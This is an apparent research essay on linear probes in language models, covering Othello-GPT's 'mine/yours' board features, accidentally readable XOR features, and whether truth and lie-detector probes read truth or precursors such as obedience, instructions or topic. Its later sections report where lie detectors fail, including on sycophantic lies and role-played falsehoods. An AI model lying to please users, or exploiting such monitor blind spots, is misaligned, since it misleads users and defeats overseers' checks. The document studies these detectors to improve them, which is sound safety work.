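The blog post *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, an earlier account of the work, speculates that the nonlinear probe extracted whose turn it was and whose disc it was, then combined the two. One result in the post supports this. A linear probe for colour was nearly perfect when trained only on one player's turns, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns if its answers were reversed. Olah had apparently predicted that the probe was doing a computation on top of a linear representation. Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers, had expected a nonlinear representation.

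So the probe did the last step itself, as the dog probe does. The successful intervention didn't reveal this, because changing a disc from white to black on any given turn also changes whose disc it is. The edit has the same effect on the legal moves under either description.

Nanda and colleagues later used a much simpler intervention. They added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no intervention. They also erased a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which left 0.02 errors.

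Using only linear probes would have prevented the Othello mistake, but it doesn't prevent the dog one. According to the blog post, if features are directions, then the model has already computed any feature that a linear probe can find. That is true for an XOR of two on-off features, at least if the layer contains nothing else that helps the probe, but not for an AND such as "snout, fur and eyes".

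"Mine" itself is probably not a simple sum of parts. Each capture of a disc reverses the one before, so a weighted sum that only counts captures can't determine who owns the disc now. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the model that attend only to one player's moves, which suggests that the model computes the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". "Empty" is much closer to a sum of inputs, since a square is empty if it hasn't appeared in the list of moves. A probe for "empty" was right 76.8 per cent of the time at the model's input and 98.9 per cent after the first attention step, which collects the earlier moves.

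The model's internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. Late in the game, the model has often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board, so it may also use shortcuts. But the basic finding has held up. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy using a method that needs no labels.

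### Combinations the model has no use for

Linear probes can often read the XOR of two features in real language models, even when the features are unrelated. Marks raised this puzzle in 2024, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) tries to explain it.

Marks had set out to disprove this. He took true and false statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement had three yes-or-no properties: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He recorded LLaMA-2-13B's activations after layer 14 at the final full stop, and tested linear probes on statements they hadn't been trained on.

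The probes could read every XOR he tried with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including "begins with Alice or contains 'not', but not both", which the model seems unlikely to need. He got similar results with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

Marks then shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed what the model had learned but kept the weights' overall statistics. Probes could still tell Alice from Bob and detect "not", because the same word still produced the same numbers. But the probe for the XOR of the two no longer beat 75 per cent, the score a probe gets by detecting "either or both" instead. The XORs therefore depend on something the model learned in training.

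The effect is real in LLaMA-2-13B, but it isn't universal. One person tried the same thing in a different model, with Alice, Bob and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for the separate features scored over 90 per cent, but the XOR probe got no higher than 75. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, another person's XOR probe beat 75 per cent only at the last layer and at one stage of training. A third person passed artificial data through random networks and could read XORs only if the input contained many copies of each feature.

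Marks favoured the explanation that the XORs arise by accident. A model computes many features for other purposes, and some of them will respond a little more, or a little less, when two unrelated properties occur together. A probe can add up enough of these weak signals to recover the XOR. Another suggestion is that the model writes one feature slightly differently when another is present, because the two compete for the same components. The model might also compute XORs with "not" because they are useful, since "not" reverses the meaning of so much else.

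*Compressed Computation* supports the idea that a readable feature can be a by-product. In a small network that learns to compute the AND of pairs of inputs, it finds that the same neurons also make the XORs readable. However, reading an XOR takes larger weights than reading one of the original inputs, about 2.4 times as large overall in the paper's worked example. A penalty on large weights therefore pushes a probe towards the original input.

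That affects whether probes work on new data. Suppose we train a probe to detect truth using only statements without "not". In those statements, "true" and "true XOR contains 'not'" always have the same value, so the probe may use both. In statements with "not", they always have opposite values. If both were equally strong in the activations, they would cancel out and the probe would be right half the time.

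Probes usually generalize better than this, probably because the XORs account for less of the variation in the activations. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, although probes transferred less well from ordinary statements to negated ones. "Alice" and "not" were among the three largest patterns of variation, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

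### What do truth probes read?

The truth of a simple statement is often an XOR too. "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar" is true because Chicago and Madagascar don't go together and the statement contains "not". If a probe is trained only on statements without "not", the precursor feature "these two things go together" predicts truth perfectly.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found what looks like this precursor. It measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every false statement scores above every true one. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored about 0 on negated versions of those facts. By the middle layers, they worked on both. The natural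 interpretation is that the early probes detect whether the things mentioned go together, and that the model accounts for "not" in later layers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a similar confusion, in which "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" activate similar neurons.

A statement's topic can also predict whether it is true in a dataset. China has so many large cities that, without careful balancing, a probe trained on city locations could treat the word "China" as a sign of truth. Sentiment causes a similar problem in tests that ask whether a film review is positive. A probe could detect that the review contains "great" and the proposed answer is "positive", which doesn't require anything we'd want to call knowledge of the truth.

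Methods that don't use labels are especially prone to this mistake. Burns and colleagues proposed showing a model the same question with each of two opposite answers, then searching for a direction that gives one answer a high value and the other a low one. Truth fits this description, but so does the XOR of the answer with any other yes-or-no property of the question. Researchers at Google DeepMind demonstrated the problem by adding "banana" or "shed" at random to the questions. The method tended to find which word had been added instead of the truth. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the method tended to find that opinion.

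### Liars, flat-earthers and instructions

Lie detection adds another complication, because models can play roles. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Each question had a true answer from the ordinary assistant and a false one from the same model playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if the character would believe it.

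Most existing probes separated the two sets of answers fairly well. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore put the true and false answers after the same instruction, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther."

They also built tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In one, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model gives the false answer a higher probability. In another, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. The table shows AUROC for several linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

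| What the probe was trained on | Separate instructions | Same character instruction | Truth against likelihood | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
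| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The most striking result is in the last column, where four probes that seemed to detect truth gave a higher score to the obedient falsehood almost every time. This is closer to recognising fish by fishermen's fingers than dogs by their snouts, because obedience isn't part of truth. The probes learned to detect obedience because honest answers are usually the ones the model is supposed to give.

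The new probe scored well because its training data included questions where the model had been told to give the wrong answer, so truth no longer correlated with obedience or likelihood. Its perfect scores on the last two tests are not very surprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 is more impressive, since the characters were not in its training data.

The new probe works on statements with and without "not", so it can't just be adding up "these go together" and "contains 'not'". The model must have combined them somehow. But Marks's results show that such combinations can be readable by accident, so the probe's accuracy doesn't settle whether the model computes a single value for truth.

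### Is there one truth feature or many?

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a truth probe trained on one kind of statement works on others. The five kinds are definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the other four.

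The probes failed on two kinds of lie, with scores of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer because the user, supposedly an expert, prefers another. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectations and counted as the lie. The score on that test doesn't fit a probe that tracks literal truth, which should score near 0, or one that tracks the user's expectations, which should score near 1.

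When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of statement together, it did well on every kind. They take this as evidence that the model has a general truth direction, as well as narrower ones that work for only one or a few kinds.

Another explanation is that the general probe adds up the narrower features, as the dog probe adds up parts. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility based on steering a smaller Llama model. They measured how much more probability the model gave the right answer to a factual question than a wrong one, on a logarithmic scale. Steering along the narrower directions raised this by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects are small, and all the questions were factual, which favours directions learned from facts. Still, the results are roughly what we'd expect if the model used several separate truth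 features and the probe combined them.

Good transfer can also be misleading if something other than the topic stays the same. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's honest and dishonest answers about geography. The probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the prompts for lying had the same structure in all three subjects, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise that structure. Each subject also had only 12 facts.

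### Probes as alarms and probes as evidence

How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Some people want it to flag outputs for a closer look. Others want evidence about what a model represents, such as whether it represents a statement as false while making it.

A probe that reads precursor features can work as an alarm. If a camera at a garden gate has to report dogs, and no foxes live nearby, a probe that adds up the parts of a dog is good enough. We can measure how often it's right on pictures from that gate, and it doesn't matter whether the network has a dog neuron. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying broadly for a similar practical reason, since a false answer can mislead a user whether the model is deceiving them or playing the role of a flat-earther.

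This argument fails if the correlation doesn't hold where the alarm is used. Whether it holds is easy to check for dogs at a gate, but much harder for deception, where the most worrying cases may be ones nobody has examples of. The probe based on "Did you lie?" looked like a decent alarm when it scored 0.901, but changing the instructions lowered its score to 0.328. Retraining the model can also weaken the correlation. Truth probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the version trained to be a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues recommend training detectors on data that are as varied as possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still get past them.

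A probe offered as evidence has to meet a stricter standard, because the claim is about the model, not just its outputs. On a common definition, lying means saying something you believe to be false. If a probe detects disobedience, or a match between a city and a country, even perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model believes its statement is false. Misinterpreting the probe could also lead people to try to fix the wrong thing, for example by steering along a direction that the model doesn't use.

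A fair objection to the strict standard is that nobody can meet it in full, since there may always be another precursor to rule out. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for likelihood, obedience and the character's beliefs almost perfectly, yet it scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character instruction. Something else caused the probe's errors, and the researchers don't know what.

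But a claim can meet this standard without being certain. The case for "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT is strong because those features explain why the linear colour probe failed, and because a simple edit along their directions changes the model's moves in line with the rules of the game. No truth probe has comparable support yet, but I expect a well-tested one would still be useful as an alarm for known kinds of falsehood.
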